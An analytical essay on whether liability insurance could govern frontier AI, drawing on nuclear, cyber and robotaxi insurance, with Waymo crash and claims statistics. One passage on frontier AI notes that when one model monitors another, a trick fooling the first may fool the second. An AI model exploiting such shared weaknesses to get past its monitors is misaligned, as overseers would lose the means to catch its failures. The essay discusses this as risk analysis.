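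Trout offers one test of the insurers' judgment. A premium implies a probability of loss. Ignoring expenses and refunds, an insurer that charges $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover breaks even if a reactor uses up its policy about once in 450 years. A 1981 study of the premiums then in force concluded that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's Rasmussen Report of 1975, which modelled the causes of accidents, had put the rate at once in 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 NRC study of actual accidents found a rate closer to the insurers'. But the 1981 study came two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so hindsight may have affected the premiums. Insurers also tend to charge extra for uncertainty, and the higher premiums that result could be mistaken for foresight.

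ANI's members kept 66 percent of the liability risk in 2019, up from about 31 percent in the late 1990s, and passed the rest to other insurers. But their confidence has limits. After six decades with few large claims, the policy on sale in 2019 covered $450 million, slightly less than the $546 million, in 2019 prices, that the original $60 million policy covered in 1957.

### Inspectors and peer pressure

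ANI's engineers look for ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful, and they send recommendations to the operator. They also review how the plant protects its workers from radiation and what it releases into the environment. Forbes (1980), an ANI engineer, wrote that routine exposure at work was becoming a more realistic source of claims than before, although the insurance was originally meant for major accidents. His department's inspections focused on programmes and management to complement the regulator's. This attention benefited worker safety, but it was directed at the most likely claims, which were not those from catastrophic accidents.

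In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health, and insurers paid about $71 million for outside claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the plant took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, almost fourteen times as much. On-site losses of that size give an operator a strong reason of its own to avoid accidents.

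The NRC afterwards required operators to insure against cleanup costs, now for at least $1.06 billion per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the power companies, sells this cover. NEIL employs its own nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses. If losses are heavy, it can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium, though it has never done so, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. New England's mill owners had made a similar commitment by signing notes for five times their premium.

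The operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island. Its staff inspect plants, grade them and share practices that work. NEIL insures only INPO's members and considers INPO's inspections when setting premiums. This gives NEIL leverage that few insurers have had, because an operator needs a licence to run a reactor, needs cleanup cover to meet the licence's terms, and must let INPO inspect its plants to buy that cover from NEIL.

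INPO relies mainly on peer pressure. Every operator knows that one bad accident can turn the public against all of them, and the political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". When one power company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO sent the warnings to the company's board and to the NRC, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. But peer pressure can also keep information from the public. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other operators pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did.

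Reddy, in a short essay on lessons for AI, suggests that operators created INPO partly because they would have to share the cost of each other's accidents. The dates give this little support, because Congress imposed the shared payments in 1975 and the operators founded INPO only later, after an accident. Trout concludes that the prospect of having to pay after a future disaster may not be enough to make companies police each other.

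### Separating the insurers from the regulator

No study that Trout cites isolates what the insurers contributed. Insurers had covered American reactors for two decades when Three Mile Island melted down. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point here, but adds that nobody knows how many such accidents would have happened without ANI. After 1979 the NRC tightened its rules at about the same time as the operators set up INPO and NEIL, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

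The Engineering Rating Factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that INPO usually keeps private, which suggests that ANI's inspectors can recognise a badly run plant. Part of the correlation may exist only because ANI considers an operator's regulatory record when it sets premiums. Even if the inspectors can recognise bad plants, nobody has shown that plants became safer after a surcharge.

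The NRC counts events that could have led to a damaged reactor core. Over the ten years to 2020, six of its eight categories declined and the other two stayed flat. The NRC takes this as a sign that its oversight works, but ANI, NEIL and INPO were inspecting the same plants. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) treats the arrangement as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies, which seems the fairest reading. The insurers and INPO probably made plants safer, but much of their power came from the NRC's ability to shut a plant down.

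### What frontier AI shares with nuclear power

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that AI resembles nuclear power, and proposes a similar liability regime for frontier AI developers. Both industries have a few large companies and could cause catastrophes, but have almost no record of them. Trout argues that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, and that an insurance premium would make them pay for that risk now. Insurers would have to pool their capital, as they did for reactors, so that no insurer would lose its investment in safety to a cheaper rival. Developers also share a reputation, and Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to hurt all of them.

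These are real similarities, and they explain why an insurer might want to do the work. The differences mostly concern whether it could.

Reactor designs change slowly, so what an inspector learns about one stays useful for years, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete before an insurer has finished studying it. Even in nuclear power, new designs made the regulator cautious. In 2021 the NRC advised Congress to extend the Act for only 10 years instead of the usual 20, mainly because new types of reactor were coming, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress nevertheless extended it by 40 years.

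Physics also limits the ways a reactor can fail, so engineers can list them and estimate the risk of each. Nobody has a comparable list for a frontier model. Its safeguards may also fail together. If a developer uses one model to monitor another, a trick that fools the first may fool the second, and multiplying their failure rates would understate the chance that both fail. Trout's own review of insurers' history finds that they price the dangers they have identified fairly well, even with few data, but that dangers they had not imagined have ruined their forecasts. Before September 2001, for example, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge.

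Harm from a reactor is easier to trace to its cause than harm from AI. Instruments can detect a release and trace it to a plant, but a cancer that appears thirty years later is much harder to trace, and ANI has recently received claims over exposures in the 1960s. With AI, tracing could become difficult earlier. Reddy gives the example of a model whose answers contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps, where a court might struggle to determine what the model caused. Deliberate attacks are also hard for the nuclear scheme to cover. ANI covers terrorism because the federal government reinsures it, and without that reinsurance ANI would probably offer one shared limit for the whole industry.

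The number of companies also matters, because the operators' $15 billion comes from 95 reactors, while five frontier developers promising the same sum would owe $3 billion each. Developers also have less of their own property at risk. A meltdown destroys the operator's reactor, but a model still works after helping someone do harm. Because developers compete for the same customers, it is harder for them to open their work to each other's inspectors. Trout acknowledges that antitrust law and distrust between rivals would both hinder this.

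Frontier developers in the United States also need no federal licence to train or release a model, so insurers and industry bodies cannot rely on a regulator's power to shut a developer down. Congress could require a licence, cap liability and direct all claims to one company, but it could not give insurers a stable model design or a list of the ways a model can fail. Without those, insurers would struggle to tell which precautions deserve a lower premium.

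## Cyber insurance: hidden losses and adapting attackers

Cyber insurers pay for data breaches, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and other failures of computer security. They have more than four million American policies, while nuclear insurers deal with a few dozen sites. They also have no equivalent of the nuclear regulator, which can close any of those sites.

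Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law, the first in any US state to make companies report thefts of personal data. People who learned that their data had been stolen sued, and companies bought insurance to cover legal fees and settlements. By 2015 the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people, according to figures quoted in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

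In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to work out what was holding back the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would improve network security as they had improved fire safety. Insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts for them, and update their terms at each yearly renewal, while a government agency might take years to write one rule.

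The market did grow, and American premiums, including those paid to foreign insurers, reached $9.8 billion in 2023, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. But Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the rest of the plan failed. They say insurers helped customers pay for incidents and avoid liability, but did little to make customers' networks harder to attack.

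### Why premiums did not reward good security

They first argue that insurers lacked data on most kinds of cyber attack. State laws required disclosure of stolen personal data, but most victims of ransomware, espionage or attacks that knock a website offline had no duty to tell anyone. These victims mostly kept quiet, because publicity could hurt their reputation and invite lawsuits. Insurers at first sold little except breach cover, since breaches were the only incidents with usable data.

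Insurers have since built up their own claims records. The NAIC reports that American insurers received nearly 50,000 cyber claims in 2024 and closed 9,941 with a payment. The market as a whole easily passes the actuaries' standard of 1,082 claims. But the largest insurer, Chubb, had only 7.9 percent of premiums. If its share of payments was the same, it made fewer than 800, and it would have to divide those again to compare customers who took a precaution with those who did not. It also can't simply wait for more claims, because old ones become less useful as attackers change their methods.

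Insurers also struggle to judge how secure a customer is. Most send a long questionnaire that asks whether the company encrypts its data, installs software updates and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company can truthfully answer yes to every question and still have encrypted its data badly or left some old accounts with only a password. Finding such gaps takes specialists. Schwarcz and Wolff write that brokers and customers push for something quicker, and an insurer that insists on a thorough test may lose the sale.

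Low premiums make thorough inspection even harder. NAIC's figures imply that the average primary policy, not counting cheap add-ons to other insurance, cost about $2,500 in 2024. An insurer that spent half of that on inspection, as Hartford did with boilers, would have about $1,250 a year to examine a company's entire network.

Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays about the same as before. Trout replies that even a crude premium discourages companies from doing too much of a risky activity, because the premium rises with company size. That may matter for an AI developer deciding how widely to deploy a model, but it matters less in cyber insurance, since a hospital will not use fewer computers because its premium went up.

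Insurers demand some precautions but often lack good evidence about which work best. Schwarcz and Wolff blame this partly on lawyers. After an attack, the insurer typically supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation, and the lawyer may not want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, because people suing the company could obtain the document. The insurer's own claims file then lacks the information the insurer most needs. Trout, who disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff on much else, accepts this point and adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

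Atkinson could trace the causes of mill fires more easily than investigators can trace the causes of cyber breaches, because a mill owner had lost his own mill and wanted to know why. A breached company's customers may sue, so its lawyer sees an honest account of the cause as a legal risk.

### The ransomware repricing

In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a surge of ransomware claims they had not foreseen, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. NAIC's data for US-based insurers show how quickly they raised prices. The last column is premiums divided by the number of policies.

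| Year | Premiums | Policies | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.31 million | $680 |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $685 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,288 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,856 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,659 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,621 |

Trout attributes the losses to the pandemic, which sent office staff home to work on poorly protected computers. He thinks insurers understood cyber risk reasonably well apart from failing to foresee the pandemic. He points out that loss ratios (claims costs as a percentage of premiums) and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels. The pandemic probably made things worse, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge from 2019, before it began. The average premium in 2024 was still more than twice that of 2019. Some customers may have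 bought more cover, but insurers seem to have restored their profits largely by charging more.

They did so within about two years, faster than Congress usually acts. But this corrected the general price level, and a company with excellent security could still have seen its premium double.

Insurers are responding differently to the latest rise in losses. The American loss ratio reached 53 percent in 2025, its second yearly increase and its first time above 50 percent since the ransomware surge, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Trout gives 40 to 60 percent as the usual target, so the business is still healthy. Premiums rose from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion, but *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* (2026) attributes most of the increase to insurers moving existing business into the country.

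Prices nevertheless fell for eight quarters in a row up to March 2026. An analyst at AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' finances, told Reinsurance News that prices had risen immediately after the ransomware surge, whereas this time the cuts were accelerating. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported that the cuts were continuing in September, though customers were finding them harder to get. Meanwhile, criminals were using AI more, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026). In such a market, a customer who dislikes an insurer's security demands can probably find a cheaper policy elsewhere.

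### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Fire insurers protected themselves by selling in many cities, but spreading policies geographically protects cyber insurers less, because companies in every country and industry use Windows and the same few cloud providers.

In June 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Trout puts the total cost at roughly $10 billion, of which insurers bore about $3 billion. Insurers paid some of that under property and other policies that did not mention computer attacks. They call such accidental cover "silent cyber". The industry needed three years and two bulletins from Lloyd's of London to deal with the problem, according to Failure First's *The Insurance Industry’s Next Silent Crisis*, and some insurers now exclude AI losses to avoid a repeat.

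The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. Its insurers refused, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action, and the two sides settled in January 2024. Many cyber insurers now explicitly exclude state-sponsored attacks. This limits insurers' potential losses but also removes their reason to prevent such attacks. Victims may also have to argue in court over who wrote the malware.

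The loss ratio for cyber insurance in 2017 was only 32.4 percent, but this is little evidence of whether anyone had priced NotPetya correctly. Trout takes it as a sign that insurers price cyber catastrophes well. Insurers lost $3 billion to NotPetya, which is more than American insurers collected in cyber premiums even in 2019. Their cyber policies can't have covered all of that while the ratio stayed so low. Much of the cost must have fallen on other kinds of policy, as Merck's did, or on insurers abroad.

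In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world with a faulty update; no attacker was involved. Trout puts the total cost in the tens of billions of dollars and the insured loss between $400 million and $1.5 billion. If the total was $20 billion, insurers paid between 2 and 8 percent of it. Early reports found no substantial rise in premiums afterwards. Trout acknowledges that insurers owe their steady profits partly to exclusions and low limits for catastrophes.

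CrowdStrike's product is endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for signs of an attack. Insurers now commonly require such software. If their customers all buy it from the same few suppliers, it can make each company safer but also make the companies more likely to suffer losses at the same time. An insurer that told thousands of AI deployers to install the same monitoring tool would face the same problem.

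Trout cites a 2023 estimate that insured cyber losses in the United States have a 1 in 250 chance each year of exceeding $30 billion, about three years of premiums. Insurers pass much of the risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, but the five largest reinsurers hold about 62 percent of that market. Since 2023 insurers have also sold catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a large enough cyber loss occurs.

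These buyers rely on causal models and have been cautious about cyber risk. *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) reports that cyber risk made up only about 1.4 percent of a $63 billion market for such securities in May 2026, or roughly $0.9 billion, and attributes the small share to the difficulty of modelling. Insurers have at various times asked the government to cover the worst losses but have not received a clear commitment.

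### What insurers did achieve

Defenders of cyber insurance think Schwarcz and Wolff describe an earlier stage of the market. Trout reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and work with cloud companies that already hold much of the information they need. Insurers have also agreed to require multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard.

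Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to grow from small beginnings into a thriving line, as cyber insurance did. They put the American cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion, but that figure is closer to the size of the world market. Growth is good for insurers, but it does not show that their customers became safer.

The new methods have not replaced the old ones. Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025 that many insurers still relied on questionnaires. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never built a proper system for verifying what customers told them.

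Some evidence suggests that security has improved. Average ransom payments by American clients of the insurance broker Aon fell by 77 percent in 2024, which NAIC attributes to better controls and negotiation. According to Reinsurance News, AM Best also believes better security is holding down losses, but attributes the improvement to greater awareness of the threat. Neither finding separates what insurers did from what companies worried about attacks would have done anyway.

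Attackers also adapted. In 2024 fraudulent phone calls meant to get past company security rose by 442 percent, and more attackers tried to trick help-desk staff. A help desk that resets a login for an attacker can undo the benefit of multi-factor authentication. In the second half of 2025, more criminals stole data without locking any files, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). Backups let a company recover from ransomware but don't keep stolen data from being exposed. The same article reports that Chubb's average claim from large businesses had nearly doubled. Cotton mills did not have this problem, because fires do not adapt to sprinklers.

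On balance, insurers spread a few useful precautions, mostly in response to heavy losses. That is more than Schwarcz and Wolff credit them with, but far less than officials hoped for in 2012.

### What an earlier reporting law could have fixed

In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) rather than keep waiting for insurers to collect the data. The Act will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

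The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule on incident reporting. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still awaiting approval on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

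Schwarcz and Wolff argue that such reporting could have begun twenty years earlier if officials had not left it to the private sector. Earlier reporting would have helped with only some of the seven conditions.

| Condition | In cyber insurance | Would early reporting have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent observable losses | Frequent, but often hidden and soon out of date | Yes, by revealing hidden incidents |
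| Inspectable hazards | Partly visible to scans; full tests cost too much for small policies | Hardly |
| Codified safe practice | A few agreed controls, with weak evidence on their effects | Yes, if reports listed the defences in place |
| Bounded and uncorrelated losses | Absent; insurers rely on limits and exclusions | No, though it would have improved the models |
| Clear causation | Weak; lawyers restrict findings and attackers hide | Partly |
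| Accidental loss | Mostly absent; CrowdStrike was an exception | No |
| Insurer leverage | Stronger when cover is scarce, weak when prices fall | No |

CIRCIA could help most with the third condition, because the Act calls for reports to describe the defences that were in place, and lawyers tend to keep that information out of claims files. But the reports go to CISA, so insurers would benefit only from what the agency chose to publish.

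Data breaches suggest that reporting alone does not let insurers base premiums on each customer's security. California required companies to disclose breaches long before they had to disclose other incidents, and this gave insurers something to price. But insurers still set most premiums by revenue and industry because they could not cheaply check how well each customer protected itself.

Insurers of AI deployers are likely to meet the same difficulty, because they too will have many small customers, with harms that are easy to hide and a few shared suppliers. Schwarcz and Wolff note that more AI losses will be accidents, with no attacker adapting to each precaution, but they doubt this advantage will help much while the technology changes so fast.

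There are few frontier AI developers, and the premium on a policy large enough to matter would pay for proper testing, so their insurers need not depend on questionnaires as cyber insurers do. But a developer facing billion-dollar lawsuits would have even more reason than a breached retailer to let its lawyers control what investigators write down.

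## Driverless cars: what insurance claims show about safety

Car insurers can compare driverless cars directly with the human drivers they replace, which is rare in AI. Insurers learn about crashes through claims, because people usually want money when another driver damages their car, and they know from billions of miles of driving how often human drivers cause crashes. Cyber insurers, by contrast, never hear of many attacks and can't say how many a careful company should expect.

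The comparison works best for robotaxis, which drive with nobody at the wheel. The leading American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo both develops the driving system and deploys the cars, so an injured person knows whom to claim against. Its record shows that its cars have been much safer than human drivers on city streets. An insurer can learn much less from that record about new kinds of road or new software, and Waymo had trouble with both in November 2026.

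### Why claims are a useful measure

Liability claims come from people with a reason to report a crash. A driver who dents a parked car may prefer not to tell anyone, but the car's owner wants the repair paid for. The driver's insurer then investigates the claim before it pays. The same kind of record exists for human drivers.

Police records have bigger gaps than insurance claims. About half of American crashes, and a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the car insurers' crash-testing institute. Some drivers don't report crashes because they want to protect their premiums. Companies running driverless cars, by contrast, long had to report even the most trivial contact to the federal regulator. One reported a car that had scraped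 its underside while turning into a parking lot. Insurance Journal (2023) lists more consistent reporting standards as another advantage of claims over police reports.

Claims are an imperfect measure of safety too. An injured person may take years to claim or settle, so recent miles can look safer than they were. A company may pay a doubtful claim to avoid bad publicity when an ordinary driver's insurer would have fought it. People may also be more willing to claim against a rich company than against a private motorist, which would make robotaxis look worse. But a robotaxi's cameras record the crash, which may discourage weak claims. It is hard to say which of these effects is largest.

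### The Waymo and Swiss Re study

Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, first compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers in 2023. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. Human drivers would have had only about four injury claims over that distance, so by the 3/n rule, zero claims was compatible with a true reduction of as little as a quarter.

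The two companies repeated the comparison in December 2024 with 25.3 million Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports that the human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. As in the earlier study, the companies adjusted the baseline by ZIP code to the areas where Waymo operated and then counted claims per mile. The match is approximate because insurers generally know where customers live but not which streets they drive on. Private motorists also use freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars then avoided. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so this difference probably made Waymo look worse in the comparison.

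| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Range for the true reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88 percent | 78–95 percent |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92 percent | 72–99 percent |

The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from Waymo's claim counts alone and assuming the human baseline is exact. Both injury claims were still open when the study came out. If four more injured people had made claims later, the reduction in injury claims would still have been 77 percent. Compared with recent human-driven models with modern safety features, a harder test, the reductions were 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injuries.

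Waymo helped carry out the study, supplied the robotaxi data and published the result. Swiss Re also has an interest in the result, because wider use of driverless cars would give it new risks to cover. Ordinary bias could not explain a gap as wide as the one between 9 claims and 78, though it might explain a smaller one.

The study is already dated, because more than 90 percent of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 came after those it covers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how to price cover when a driverless fleet moves into new conditions, still cites the 25.3-million-mile figures for its claims comparison.

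### What the larger crash counts add

IIHS has since done its own comparison, using crashes instead of claims. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to the federal regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads left 736. The researchers read each account and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78 percent of these crashes to the police. The test is subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted the "maybe" cases against the robotaxis.

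| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76 percent |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35 percent |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71 percent |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3 percent |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68 percent |

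The interval around the overall reduction runs from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix and human drivers did not, but adjusting for this only changes the overall reduction to 67 percent. The cities are harder to compare with each other. Arizona drivers must report crashes that cause $300 of damage, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000, so the human crash rate in Phoenix looks higher because more minor crashes are reported. The San Francisco baseline includes Oakland and other places where Waymo hardly drove. Austin's figure is very unreliable because it comes from two crashes.

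The 68 percent reduction is smaller than the 88 percent in the Swiss Re study, but the two studies measured different things. IIHS counted every crash a Waymo car was in, including those where another driver ran into it. Its researchers thought the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main cause in only 10 of the 64 crashes. The Swiss Re study counted liability claims, which are the right measure for a liability insurer because they mostly leave out crashes that were someone else's fault.

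Injuries fell by 81 percent, more than crashes did, but part of that drop was not due to safer driving. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Empty cars could also have lowered the number of injury claims in the Swiss Re study.

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo says the 82 percent reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. That many crashes is enough to measure the rate fairly precisely. But Waymo produced the analysis itself, and the miles came from many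 versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such constant change makes it hard to draw firm conclusions.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles and could easily have none by chance. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on Waymo's rate of 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

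A fleet needs about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the upper limit down to the human rate in those cities, and about 273 million to bring it down to the national rate. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) gives the national rate as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. This rate is lower than the one for those cities partly because it includes freeways and counts deaths rather than the vehicles involved in them.

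Those distances would show only that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers. Showing that it is 80 percent less deadly, measured against the local rate, would take about 680 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash, even if another driver caused it, would raise the requirement in the easiest case from 136 million miles to about 215 million. Waymo covered more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could drive 680 million in under four years. But it would have replaced the software many times by then, so the early miles would be weak evidence about the cars on the road.

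*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper, examined how far autonomous vehicles would have to travel to prove themselves reliable. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites its argument that side-by-side comparisons will not be enough without other measures. Insurance claims are one such measure, because minor crashes happen often enough to measure. Using claims to judge the risk of death assumes that a system that avoids minor crashes also avoids fatal ones. That is plausible for human drivers, but a machine could be excellent at parking and braking and still fail badly in some rare situation.

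### What insurers know about driver assistance

Most drivers will first encounter automation as a driving aid in their own car. Insurers study these systems through IIHS and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Wakeman (2025) states in *Vehicle technology & automation from a safety and insurance perspective* that car insurers fund both entirely. IIHS has crash-tested cars since the 1990s, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A crash test shows how well a car's body protects people, and the result holds until the manufacturer redesigns the body. To find out which cars crash less, HLDI collects claims from insurers that cover 85 percent of America's private passenger vehicles.

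With that many claims, HLDI can separate the effects of individual features. In BMW and Mini models, according to Edmunds, automatic emergency braking was associated with a 7 percent fall in collision claims, which pay for damage to the owner's own car, and a 13 percent fall in claims for damage to other people's property. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car ahead, had 25 percent fewer property claims. Adding a feature that kept the car in the centre of its lane, in a more expensive package, was associated with almost no further reduction.

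Partial automation steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records or insurance claims that it prevents crashes, and the institute's president compared it to power windows. Simpler warning and braking systems have a better record. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes a study of Mazda models from 2015 to 2023, in which the benefits of these systems grew as Mazda combined and updated them.

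The finding on partial automation is less certain than it sounds. HLDI's claims data do not show whether the system was switched on or what kind of road the car was on, according to Automotive Fleet. These systems mostly work on fast roads, and any benefit there could be hidden by the many low-speed collisions in town. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police records from 17 states and looked only at the kinds of crash that the systems might prevent, but she still couldn't tell whether the systems had been on.

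Claims data are therefore better for judging the safety of a robotaxi than that of a partly automated car. In a robotaxi the machine is always driving, so every crash is evidence of how well it drives. In a partly automated car, an insurer needs the car's log to know who was in control. Without that log, the fifth condition, clear causation, is only partly met.

### From fewer claims to lower premiums

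A fall in claims does not lead to an equal fall in the premium. Each remaining claim may cost more, because sensors are expensive to repair. In the BMW example, the 7 percent fall in collision claims would save the insurer nothing if the average repair cost rose by 7.5 percent. The part of the premium that does not go toward claims need not fall at all.

For a robotaxi fleet, the harder problem is deciding how far to trust a short record. Under the actuaries' usual square-root rule, Waymo's 11 claims would get a weight of about 10 percent. An insurer that gave the other 90 percent to the record of human drivers would estimate Waymo's claims at only 9 percent below the human level, although the actual count was 89 percent below it. Applied mechanically, the rule also requires a safer fleet to drive further before its record gets full weight, for which the standard is 1,082 claims. Human drivers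 would produce that many in about 263 million miles, but at Waymo's rate it would take about 2.5 billion.

A sensible insurer would not follow the rule that far. Eleven claims are too few to estimate Waymo's claim rate precisely, but they are enough to show that it is well below the human rate. An insurer can base its price on a rate near the upper end of the plausible range, which for property damage is about 22 percent of the human claim rate. A fleet could fairly ask for a large discount on this basis, provided that next year's driving resembles the driving in the record.

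### Thousands of cars with the same driver

In November 2025 Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California. Neither the Swiss Re nor the IIHS study covered driverless freeway trips, so they provided no evidence of how the cars would behave there.

Waymo's driverless cars sometimes handled roadworks badly. After incidents in May 2026, California restricted the company's freeway driving. Waymo paused its freeway service nationwide, made corrections and gradually restored the service from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it. Sataua reports that Waymo then stopped driverless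 freeway rides in every city but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

Waymo's driverless cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between October 1 and November 6, according to the federal recall notice described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo sent out a software update on November 6 to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones. On November 19 the company filed two recalls, one for entering closed lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

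A mistake shared by the whole fleet is a milder form of correlated loss than a cyberattack or a city fire. Each car makes the mistake only when it meets the situation, so claims would arrive over weeks, and Waymo can take the fleet off the road in the meantime. Even if every one of the 4,488 cars caused a $100,000 claim, the total would be about $450 million, which is much less than insurers lost to NotPetya, though it would be a disaster for a small insurer that held the whole policy. Any insurer of the fleet also loses the steadiness of a large pool, because all the cars in effect have the same driver. Human drivers have different habits, so one driver's blind spot is little guide to the others'.

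The shared software also lets a good correction reach the whole fleet at once, an advantage no insurer of human drivers has had. Teaching four thousand people to drive correctly around traffic cones would take years. But the November update shows that a correction can fail, and an insurer would need its own tests to know whether one had worked.

Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If that is true, they probably led to no liability claims, and an insurer that looked only at claims would have seen nothing wrong. Hartford's inspectors found thin plates and stuck valves before the boilers burst. For robotaxis, the equivalent warning signs are near misses, and the operator holds most of the records of them.

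### Depending on the operator's data

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes useful mileage figures, and no national rule requires the others to do so. IIHS could count crashes by Waymo's competitors, but it could not calculate their crash rates. Companies had redacted parts of nearly all the crash accounts its researchers read, and had redacted some completely. The president of IIHS said the present system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

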